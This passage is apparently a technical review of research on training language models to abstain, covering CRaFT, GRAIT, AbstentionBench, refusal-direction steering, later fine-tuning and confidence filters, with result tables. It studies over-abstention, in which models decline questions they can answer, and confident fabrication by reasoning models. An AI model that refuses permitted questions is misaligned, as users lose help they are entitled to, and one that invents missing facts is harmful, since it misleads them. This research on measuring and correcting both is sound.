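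In a static conflict, two questions look almost the same to the model but carry opposite labels. A model may represent "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" and "What is the capital of Burundi?" very similarly, while the training data pair one with an answer and the other with "I don't know". The two examples pull the model in opposite directions, and it may end up declining both. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues take the model's internal representation of each unknown question and find the most similar known question:

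conflict rate = unknown questions whose closest known question has similarity above 0.97 / all unknown questions.

They found substantial conflict across several combinations of model and dataset.

A dynamic conflict arises when labels go out of date during training, so that training still teaches the model to say "I don't know" to a question it can now answer. To show this, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well, a step they call rehearsal, and then retested it. Among the 5,175 MMLU questions where the model had given the right option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69 per cent.

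That figure probably overstates the problem, because a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 counts as an improvement even though the model is still unlikely to answer correctly. The probability rose for only 1,169 of the roughly 8,900 questions that started at 0.5 or above, so rehearsal may partly have made the model's probabilities less extreme. On TriviaQA, where the score was the share of ten sampled answers that were right, only 12 to 23 per cent of the low-scoring questions improved.

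### Choosing training questions with CRaFT

Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the questions before abstention training:

1. Measure how often the model is right on each question and how certain it is. For open-ended questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning among ten sampled answers.
2. Run the rehearsal and measure again.
3. From the questions the model usually gets right, keep those it is most certain about, with their answers.
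4. From the rest, drop those that improved during rehearsal. Keep those the model is least certain about and pair them with "I don't know".

Zhu and colleagues filter by certainty because a tiny change in a question's representation can flip an answer from right to wrong, while certainty changes smoothly. Similar questions should therefore be filtered the same way. This argument works for a right-or-wrong label, but not for their multiple-choice tests, where they measure correctness by the probability of the right option, which also changes smoothly.

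The filter also removes confident mistakes. If the model wrongly answers "Bamako" to a question ten times out of ten, Step 4 will tend to leave that question out, so the model gets little practice at declining the questions where its errors are most persistent. The written algorithm also drops questions that rehearsal left unchanged, which on TriviaQA would include questions the model fails every time, but a diagram in the same paper drops only those that improved. A developer copying the method should check how the code treats unchanged questions.

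The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 5,000 MMLU questions or 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They tested for transfer on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and Natural Questions. The table gives right and wrong answers for the Llama 3 model, as percentages of all questions. "Plain labels" means sorting by correctness alone, as in R-Tuning.

| Test | Original: right / wrong | Plain labels: right / wrong | CRaFT: right / wrong | Combined score, plain → CRaFT |
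|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 20.4 → 34.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 12.2 → 21.4 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 18.8 → 21.5 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 | −0.1 → 0.4 |

The combined score, which they call the Truthful Helpfulness Score, works out as

right − (R₀/W₀) × wrong,

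where R₀ and W₀ are the original model's shares of right and wrong answers. This is the familiar penalty for errors, with λ set to R₀/W₀. The original model scores 0, and so on average does a copy that declines at random, so a positive score is a sign of real improvement. But the penalty varies a great deal between tests, from 0.7 on Natural Questions to 4.1 on ARC-Challenge for this model.

CRaFT had a higher combined score than training on plain labels in all eight comparisons across the two models. In seven of them it also declined more often and gave fewer right answers, so the higher scores didn't come from curing over-abstention. The filtering seems to produce a more cautious model that makes far fewer mistakes. On MMLU, the Llama 3 model declined 37 per cent of questions after CRaFT and 14.5 per cent after training on plain labels. CRaFT reduced right answers by 10.6 percentage points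 and wrong answers by 12, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.9 times the credit for a right one.

Neither filter was reliable by itself. On TriviaQA, selecting by certainty alone lowered the Llama 3 model's combined score from 18.8 to 12.8, and on ARC-Challenge, using rehearsal alone lowered it from 12.2 to 6.5. In both the CRaFT and the plain sets, four out of five training examples were abstentions. That mix would push a model towards declining to answer even if no labels conflicted, so repeating the experiment with natural proportions would better test how much the conflicts matter.

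### Weighting examples by their gradients

In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) look for conflicts in the training signal by comparing the gradients of training examples. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also helps the model learn the other.

For each unknown question x, the method computes g(x), the gradient for learning to reply "I don't know" to it. It compares this with two averages. One, ḡ_U, is the average of the same gradient over all unknown questions. The other, ḡ_K, is the average gradient for learning to reply "I don't know" to questions the model can answer, which is exactly what training should avoid. The comparisons give two scores:

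refusal influence = g(x) · ḡ_U

stable influence = g(x) · (ḡ_U − ḡ_K).

GRAIT keeps the unknown questions with the highest refusal influence, since training on these is the most efficient way to teach the model to decline in general. During training, it weights each question in proportion to exp(stable influence/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. Suppose two questions both score 0.8 against ḡ_U, but one scores 0.7 against ḡ_K and the other 0.2. Their stable influences are the differences between these scores, 0.1 and 0.6. With τ = 0.5, the second question gets e¹, or about 2.7, times the weight of the first, because training the model to decline it does less to make the model decline questions it can answer.

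Computing a full gradient for every question would take a lot of computation, so Zhu and colleagues use a low-rank adapter and compress its gradients with random projections. They report that GRAIT outperforms earlier methods overall on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. However, GRAIT fixes each example's weight before the main training starts, so the weights can go out of date as the model's knowledge shifts. Preferring examples close to the average may also leave less variety in the training set, which could hurt transfer.

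### When the model gets retrieved documents

Many products search for documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that this can make a model over-abstain even if it has had no abstention training. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with no documents, with ten irrelevant documents, or with one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones.

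They also trained several versions of the model. One used R-Tuning, with no documents in the training prompts. Another was trained with only irrelevant documents to answer known questions and decline the rest. A mixed version added examples with relevant documents, where the target was always the answer. Each cell below gives the share of known questions declined, then the share of all questions answered correctly, calculated from the published precision and refusal rates.

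| Documents supplied | Untrained | R-Tuning | Irrelevant documents in training | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 40% | 10.5% / 32% | 3.9% / 40% | 0% / 41% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% / 11% | 67.8% / 8% | 27.0% / 33% | 2.0% / 41% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% / 86% | 6.6% / 79% | 17.1% / 64% | 0% / 83% |

When given no documents, the untrained model declined none of the questions it knew the answers to, but it declined more than a third of them when given ten useless documents. R-Tuning almost doubled that share. Zhou and colleagues conclude that R-Tuning teaches a model to decline according to its internal state, but not to resist misleading text. If useless documents make the model unsure, it is more likely to decline after R-Tuning.

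Training with irrelevant documents reduced the problem but created another. When one document did contain the answer, this version still declined 17 per cent of the questions it already knew the answers to, and it answered 22 percentage points fewer correctly than the untrained model. It had probably learned to ignore any documents that came with the question. Zhou and colleagues' overall accuracy score hides much of this loss because it counts declining as correct if the model didn't know the fact from memory, even when a document contains the answer.

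The mixed version looks best in the table only because it hardly ever abstained. With ten irrelevant documents, it answered 94 per cent of questions and got more than half of them wrong. None of these versions both used good documents and abstained sensibly when it had none.

Another remedy checks the model's uncertainty twice, with and without the documents. If the model is confident from memory, the system ignores the documents. If the documents make the model much more confident, the system uses them. Otherwise, it uses a threshold to decide whether to decline. For the version trained on irrelevant documents, over-abstention was 18 per cent with this method, compared with 46 per cent with a single threshold. Zhou and colleagues report that result only for prompts in which every document was irrelevant. A developer should test the same known questions under all three conditions in the table,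 since a test without documents would have missed most of the damage here.

### Is abstention a general skill?

A model transfers poorly when it declines sensibly on questions like those in its training set but guesses, or declines almost at random, on others. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues) argues that abstention is a general skill that a model can learn on some tasks and apply to others. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) is much less hopeful. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it found that instruction tuning has difficulty carrying abstention across subjects and model settings.

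The CRaFT experiment supports the pessimistic view on one important test. After training on TriviaQA, the Llama 3 model declined more than half of the Natural Questions set, but 59 per cent of the answers it still gave were wrong, compared with 60 per cent before training. On TriviaQA itself, that share fell from 33 to 20 per cent. The model became more willing to decline new questions, but not much better at choosing which ones to decline.

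That failure may be partly due to the model getting worse at answering questions. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on unaltered TriviaQA answers, its share of right answers on Natural Questions fell from 40 to 21 per cent. A model that gets worse at answering can make more mistakes even if it chooses well which questions to answer. The Llama 2 model did better under CRaFT, and its share of wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 71 to 59 per cent.

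The two camps also rely on evidence from different kinds of transfer. R-Tuning's strongest results on new data came from unanswerable questions, which a model can often recognise from their wording, and from a reading task similar to some of its training tasks. Yang and colleagues saw useful transfer between sets of factual questions but almost none to multiple-choice exams. Calling abstention a "general skill" therefore seems too strong, because some tendency to abstain often transfers, but good judgement about when to abstain transfers less reliably.

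A fair test of transfer holds out an entire question format and an entire reason for abstaining, instead of a random sample of questions. It should also compare the trained model with the original at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), because otherwise a general increase in abstaining will look like transfer. To improve transfer, developers can include more varied formats and reasons for abstaining in the training data, and add a few hundred examples from the setting where people will use the model.

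### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* gives a much broader test than most training studies use. Its creators, at Meta, started with 82 candidate datasets and kept those where at least some questions call for abstention. The result covers 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they group into six situations:

| Situation | Why a definite answer is wrong | Invented example |
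|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did Einstein refuse his Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the current mayor of Lyon? |
| Subjective | It depends on personal views | Which is the best symphony? |
| Underspecified context | The material supplied lacks a key detail | How long will the trip take at this speed? (no distance given) |
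| Underspecified intent | The question could mean several things | When did the war end? |

Four of the sources are the familiar ALCUNA, FalseQA, Known-Unknown Questions and SQuAD 2.0. The other general ones are BBQ (social bias), two tasks from BIG-Bench, CoCoNot, FreshQA (recent events), MediQ (medicine), MoralChoice, MuSiQue, (QA)², QASPER, SituatedQA and WorldSense. For mathematics, the benchmark includes Unanswerable Math Word Problems. Three more sets consist of problems from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU with all the background before the final question removed, so a model might see only "How much did she spend in total?" A team that has trained on any of these datasets should leave that dataset out of the test.

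The main evaluation included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, four Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 32B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. Recall on the unanswerable questions ranged from almost perfect on BIG-Bench's known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model was best on every dataset. The Llama models' average recall barely changed from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

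More accurate models were not always better at abstaining. Abstention improved with accuracy on the altered GSM8K problems, but on FreshQA the more accurate models abstained less.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can abstain less than the ordinary models they came from. In a comparison of DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and of s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B, abstention dropped by 24 per cent on average. It dropped even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The reasoning models often invented information missing from the question, or gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their working. Letting them reason for longer improved accuracy but generally made abstention worse.

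Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning training in general. The Tülu 3 models, which their developers released after each stage of training, provide some support. Training as a whole improved abstention except on questions with underspecified context, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced it. If every training problem has a solution, the model isn't trained to recognize problems without one.

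*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem is unsolvable, but fail to turn it into an explicit abstention. If so, the remedy is to include unsolvable problems in reasoning training and reward the model for abstaining. *AbstentionBench* reports that a carefully written system prompt also raised abstention recall, but expresses doubt that prompting fixes the underlying problem.

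The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. More recent results come from small open models. In 2026, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma3 base models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on ordinary instruction data. On a shortened version of the benchmark, the fine-tuned models abstained on 35 to 48 per cent of the questions that called for it. These results may not apply to frontier models, but they suggest that newer base models still need abstention training.

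### Do the kinds of abstention share a mechanism?

If one internal mechanism controlled every kind of abstention, training on one kind should improve the others. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) looked for such a mechanism in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It compared abstention on ambiguous questions, abstention from lack of knowledge, and safety refusal.

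For each kind they built matched pairs of prompts that differ in as little as possible. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" is answerable, while the same question about the invented novel "Starlight Reverie" is not. They averaged the model's internal activations over 64 prompts of each type and subtracted:

r = mean activation for prompts that call for abstention − mean activation for prompts that don't.

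Scaled to length 1, this gives an "abstention direction" r̂. While the model processes a new prompt, the researchers change its activations x to

x′ = x + m r̂.

A positive m should make the model abstain more and a negative m less. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, this worked for all three kinds, except that the model already refused every harmful request, so it could not refuse more. Adding the direction could also make the model decline answerable questions. The effects were nearly the same whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first.

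Changing one kind of abstention often affected another. The model initially expressed uncertainty when asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. After the researchers subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. The lack-of-knowledge and safety directions each affected both of the other kinds of abstention, while the ambiguity direction affected lack-of-knowledge abstention but not safety refusal.

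The directions themselves overlap only slightly. At the layers with the strongest effects, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.19 between lack of knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and lack of knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. The similarity of two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would typically differ from zero by about 0.02, so the overlap is unlikely to be pure chance. But even for the most similar pair, less than 4 per cent of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

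This fits the mixed results on transfer. A small shared part could spread a general willingness to decline, while the larger separate parts would explain why good judgement on one kind of question doesn't ensure it on another. Because of the overlap, a developer who reduces over-abstention should check that safety refusals still work, and one who loosens safety refusals should check for more hallucination.

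The evidence is still limited. Itai and colleagues computed and tested the directions on prompts built in the same way, so the effects may be weaker on ordinary questions. All their lack-of-knowledge prompts are also about invented things rather than real facts that the model never learned.

### How later fine-tuning erodes abstention

Suppose a company trains a model to say "I don't know" and then fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations. Nearly all of the replies in those conversations give an answer, so the fine-tuning unintentionally pushes the model back towards guessing, as ordinary instruction tuning does.

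In the CRaFT experiment, the original Llama 3 model declined 33 per cent of MMLU questions and 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions when a prompt allowed it to. Versions fine-tuned on ordinary answers to each set declined 0 and 7 per cent respectively. Differences in the prompts may account for part of the drop, and the original model had no special abstention training. Still, the drop is consistent with Becker and colleagues' finding that training replies containing facts the model does not know can cancel the effect of hundreds of refusals.

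Developers can detect this failure by repeating the same abstention test after every later round of training. Task tests alone won't show it, since they usually reward guessing. The short version of *AbstentionBench* that Luo and colleagues used has only 1,800 prompts, 100 from each of 18 datasets.

### Deleting, reweighting or rewriting examples

Luo and colleagues asked which examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set strengthen or weaken abstention, and what a developer should do with them. They used 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data and four base models. To rank the examples, they used influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

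influence of example z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here f measures how much probability the model assigns to abstaining replies to 300 unanswerable questions, L(z, θ) is the loss on the example, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. If the influence is positive, giving the example more weight should strengthen abstention.

In one "supposedly helpful" example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply is that she is fictional. In a "supposedly harmful" one, the user asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the reply is a confident comparison. Ordinary data containing replies like this can teach a model to guess.

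The researchers took the 1,600 most helpful or most harmful examples, 2.5 per cent of the set, and either deleted them, doubled their weight, replaced the replies with abstentions, or replaced the replies with sentences agreeing to help. After each change they retrained the model from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order.

Deleting and reweighting examples had weak and inconsistent effects. Deleting supposedly harmful examples didn't reliably strengthen abstention, and some changes had the opposite of the predicted effect. Changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 didn't produce a clear pattern either.

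Rewriting worked much better. Replacing replies with abstentions raised recall, and replacing them with offers to help lowered it. Larger numbers of rewritten examples generally had larger effects. The table gives recall, then precision, after rewriting replies as abstentions:

| Model | No change | Random examples | Supposedly helpful examples | Supposedly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
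| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% / 66.3% | 38.5% / 66.3% | 43.0% / 63.1% | 49.0% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% / 74.6% | 47.6% / 67.2% | 56.1% / 69.4% | 63.2% / 63.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% / 72.5% | 47.5% / 72.3% | 62.8% / 66.0% | 49.3% / 71.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% / 77.0% | 50.2% / 72.7% | 59.7% / 70.7% | 63.3% / 67.7% |

The influence ranking clearly helps, since rewriting random examples had much less effect. But precision fell in every model, and the harm is greater than the "minor" penalty Luo and colleagues describe. For OLMo2-7B, the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain stayed at 70 per cent after the researchers rewrote the supposedly harmful examples. Judging from the published figures, the model's abstention rate rose by about 16 percentage points on unanswerable questions and about 13 on answerable ones, probably because the method replaces a reply with a stock abstention whether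 or not the question has an answer.

The effects were strongest on unknown answers and false premises, which made up most of the 300 target questions. For underspecified context, rewriting the chosen examples often had less effect than rewriting random ones. This again suggests that a developer has to train for each kind of abstention separately.

The study trained base models from scratch on altered data, so it doesn't directly show an abstention-trained model losing the behaviour. The nearest evidence is that the gain from rewriting supposedly helpful examples often appeared early in training and faded as the model saw more ordinary data. A developer could test for this loss directly by fine-tuning one copy of an abstention-trained model on the original data and another on the rewritten data, then comparing them.

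The most useful lesson for anyone fine-tuning such a model is to correct misleading replies instead of just deleting them. A ranking computed with OLMo2-1B also found effective examples for the three other models, so the ranking needn't come from the model being fine-tuned, and the search takes much less compute. Someone should then check each selected question and write an abstention only where the model lacks the answer. If the later data can't be changed, training abstention last is safer, as when combining adapters.

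## Comparing the trained model with a filter on its answers

Instead of training a model to abstain, a developer can let it answer every question, then withhold the answers that score below a confidence threshold. Researchers call this selective answering.

### What each estimator costs

Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind R-Tuning) built filters from four estimators:

- Token probability, averaged over the words of the final answer, is almost free, because the model computes it anyway.
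- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" rather than "False" when a new prompt asks whether its answer is true. This takes one extra pass over a short prompt.
- Semantic entropy is the entropy measure from R-Tuning-U, except that answers with the same meaning count as one. The system has to generate ten more replies and compare their meanings. If each reply runs to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the limit for one of the models tested, that adds over 20,000 tokens per question.
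- A probe on the model's internal state at the end of its reply costs very little to run, but the developer has to grade a set of answers to fit it, and refit it whenever the model changes.

The table shows how well some of these methods choose what to withhold. The figures are averages over three models and three question sets. Each filter is adjusted so that the model answers as often as one trained with TruthRL. The figure for random withholding was back-calculated from the published risks.

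| Method | Withheld questions the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Random withholding | About 55% |
| Token probability | 59.5% |
| P(True) | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL's own abstentions | 84.3% |

Token probability was hardly better than chance. The models reasoned before answering, and that reasoning probably determined the answer, so its tokens had high probability whether or not it was right. A developer who tries only this estimator could wrongly conclude that filtering doesn't work.

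### Better answers or better abstentions?

Semantic entropy chose what to withhold as well as TruthRL did, yet TruthRL still had the lower risk. The difference lies in answering ability, the other part of Zhang and colleagues' split of risk. For any coverage c, the split is

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's risk when it answers everything. G_ans, the answering ability, is the net number of corrections divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong, as in the table above.

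In the 1,000-question example, r₀ is 0.40 and c is 0.69. The trained model has a G_ans of 10/690 and a G_dis of 220/310, so its risk is

0.580 − 0.014 − 0.319 = 0.246,

allowing for rounding.

TruthRL's G_ans averaged 5.07 percentage points across the nine combinations of model and question set, whereas a filter has a G_ans of zero because filtering doesn't change the answers.

The split is arithmetically exact, but it scores every abstention by the original model's answer. If training makes the model forget a fact and the model then sensibly declines the question, G_dis counts this as a mistake because the original model answered correctly. It also credits the trained model for declining a question that the original model got wrong but the trained model could now answer. The two abilities are therefore harder to separate than the formula makes them appear.

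### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If the advantage lies in the answers, a developer could train the model only to answer well, then use a filter to decide when it abstains. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". During training, they give a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which all answered from memory. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Each row below gives the mean risk measured at one abstention-trained method's coverage, so figures can be compared only within a row. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

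| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 24.77% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.22% | 31.37% | 27.27% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 26.14% | 25.53% | 22.55% |

In all nine combinations, R-Tuning did worse than a semantic-entropy filter applied to the model before fine-tuning. A developer considering this kind of fine-tuning should therefore try a filter first. R-Tuning updated every weight in these tests, so training an adapter instead might do somewhat better or worse.

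The result for TruthRL is much closer. TruthRL beat the filters on the untrained model by about four points, but TAPS with a probe beat TruthRL by 1.5 points on average, winning 17 of 27 comparisons. That whole margin comes from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was 5.05 points ahead. On the other two models it was 0.3 points behind. Qwen3-8B is the only one of the three built as a reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues think this makes TAPS promising for such models, but a result from one model isn't enough to establish that.

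Accuracy training can also damage the confidence signals that a filter relies on. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, but for Llama it often made token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy much worse at ranking answers. On Natural Questions, with coverage matched to R-Tuning's, accuracy training raised Llama's risk from 32.1 to 34.8 per cent when the filter used semantic entropy. With a refitted probe, the risk fell from 31.5 to 28.3 per cent. A developer who retrains a model should therefore refit the probe and recheck the other estimators.

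The filter's clearest advantage is control over coverage. When Zhang and colleagues gave abstentions the same reward as errors, −1, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question. Raising the abstention reward to −0.9 cut coverage abruptly, and raising it further had little consistent effect. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group probably explains the abrupt drop, because in a group of only errors and abstentions, rescaling makes a reward difference of 0.1 count as much as a difference of 1.

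For Qwen3-8B, adding a probe on top of TruthRL worked about as well as TAPS on TriviaQA. On the other two datasets, the combination was sometimes better at low coverage, while TAPS was better near TruthRL's own coverage. Training and filtering can therefore work together when a developer wants a very cautious system.

These results cover only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and short factual questions that have answers. Each model was trained and tested on questions from the same collection, so the study doesn't test whether the training transfers to other collections. TAPS doesn't save training compute compared with TruthRL, since both use the same kind of reinforcement learning. The grading seems sound, since the judge agreed with human graders on 273 of 300 replies and failed to credit a right answer in 25 of the other 27.

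### A trained filter on unfamiliar questions

A scoring adapter like those of Kapoor and colleagues can also act as the filter. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared such an adapter with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. They graded four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and trained the adapter to predict which were right. They used another 500 questions to convert its score into a probability. The system showed an answer only if that probability exceeded a threshold, set at either 0.65 or 0.85.

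On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, the adapter answered more often and more accurately than a filter using the original model's P(True), which the researchers had calibrated on the same 500 questions. Averaged over both thresholds and three training runs, coverage was 30.9 per cent for the adapter and 20.2 per cent for the filter, and risk was 14.5 and 23.0 per cent respectively. Four variants of reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains, but they were trained on only 504 questions, which makes this weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

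The trained filter did less well on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. It still beat the P(True) filter, but scored below a system that never answers. Terven and colleagues used the conversion from score to probability from TriviaQA without refitting it, which may be why the filter showed too many answers.

### What training offers that a filter lacks

A model trained to abstain generates only one reply per question, whether it answers or abstains. This takes much less computation than semantic entropy, which needs eleven replies per question, but hardly any less than a probe.

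For open models, distribution is a stronger argument for training. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained behaviour. A filter is a separate component that they may leave out, and a probe works only if the software running the model gives access to its internal activations.

Training can also teach a model to give a reason for its uncertainty. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the model write its answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, then a confidence score. In one example, the model names the founder of a journal and points out that the evidence for part of its answer is indirect. A user can check this comment, so it is more helpful than a bare "I don't know". But the reward covers only the answer, the confidence score and the format, so nothing in the training checks that the analysis is true or explains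 the score.

Unanswerable questions are the hardest case for a filter. If someone asks why human blood is colourless, a filter can hide a bad explanation, but it can't replace it with the correction that blood is red. A filter that uses semantic entropy may also let through a mistake that the model repeats every time, because the entropy is low.

There is some evidence that a learned judgement can still help. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes Qwen3 models that were trained to judge their own solutions on answerable maths problems only. The models still often wrote confident answers to unanswerable questions, but when they then judged those answers, they gave them low confidence, even outside mathematics. A filter could use that judgement to withhold them. Zhang and colleagues tested no unanswerable questions, so their comparison leaves out one of the main reasons to train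 a model to abstain.

### Setting the answer rate in the prompt

A trained model's answer rate is fixed, but this would be less of a disadvantage if users could change the rate in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Moon tested this on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. In the prompt, Moon instructed the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a threshold t, and told them that abstaining would earn t points. Some prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

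A model that follows the rule should abstain more as t rises. The table gives the share of 500 questions on which each model abstained. The last three rows come from exploratory tests of other models.

| Model | Rule only: t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 | With the added line: t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% / 20% / 19% | 93% / 91% / 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% / 70% / 68% | 97% / 97% / 98% |
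| OLMo 2 32B | 40% / 36% / 37% | 97% / 98% / 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% / 17% / 19% | 63% / 66% / 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% / 16% / 14% | 38% / 40% / 41% |

The added line greatly increased abstention, but the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, a stricter threshold made the 12 versions abstain slightly less. Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, expressing the same rule as penalty points gave 24 per cent abstention, and two paraphrases gave 35 and 10 per cent. Telling a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer, without giving a threshold, gave 55 per cent.

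These models might have lacked a good estimate of their chance of being right, so Moon also supplied one. Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, yet the threshold barely changed how often it abstained on ordinary questions. Applying a known probability seems to be a separate skill from judging one's own answers.

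Moon then applied the threshold outside the model, using P(True) after converting it to a probability with graded answers from the same question sets. Each cell below gives coverage, then accuracy on the answered questions:

| Threshold t | Rule with the added line | Filter on P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 82% | 46% / 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% / 84% | 17% / 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% / 81% | 4% / 89% |

The filter's design guarantees that its coverage follows the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter scored clearly better than the prompted models, which declined far too many questions. At 0.75, the difference was too small to be sure of. Moon found no clear difference in how well the two chose which questions to answer when both answered the same number, so the filter's main benefit here is control over how many questions are answered.

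That benefit depends on graded answers from similar questions. When Moon fitted the filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the filtered model answered 29 per cent of questions and scored worse than never answering. Terven and colleagues found the same weakness. The filter doesn't need many graded answers, though. For OLMo 3 7B at the same threshold, a filter fitted on 200 graded answers did slightly better than never answering, while one fitted on 100 did slightly worse. P(True) without conversion did far worse.

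Adapters trained to follow the rule learned it only partly. Moon first trained OLMo 3 7B with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. A second adapter, trained with four thresholds, did better. It answered 64 per cent at 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.75. It beat never answering at 0.4 and 0.6, which it hadn't trained on, but was no better than never answering at 0.75. Asking for a short reply raised its coverage back to 93 per cent.

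The second adapter also saw more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement. The first method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At a threshold of 0.75, which it hadn't been trained on, the adapted model scored higher than it would have by never answering. Training can therefore make an open model respond to a stated threshold, but a developer who needs a dependable answer rate should still set that rate outside the model.

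### Training directly for selective answering

Luo and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method they call RLSR ("reinforcement learning for selection reward"). The model states a confidence with each answer, and a filter outside the model shows only the answers whose confidence is above a threshold. Training rewards the model for giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

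During training, the method pools N replies to many different questions and ranks them from the least confident (r = 1) to the most confident (r = N). Each reply gets a weight

α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1),

and earns +α if it is right and −α if it is wrong. With five replies, the weights are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. A mistake that the model states most confidently therefore costs over eleven times as much as one it states least confidently. The weights come from the formula for the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), so the training targets that measure directly. The real pools contained 1,536 replies, and the researchers trained only a rank-1 adapter.

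They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that supplies documents but sometimes leaves out the ones containing the answer. For comparison, they trained the same model once for accuracy alone and once with RLCR, which rewards calibrated confidence. Each cell gives the AURC (lower is better) on HotpotQA, then on six other datasets.

| Confidence score | Accuracy training | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
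| Stated by the model, one reply | 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.41 |
| Token probability, one reply | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.46 |
| Agreement among eight replies | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.37 |

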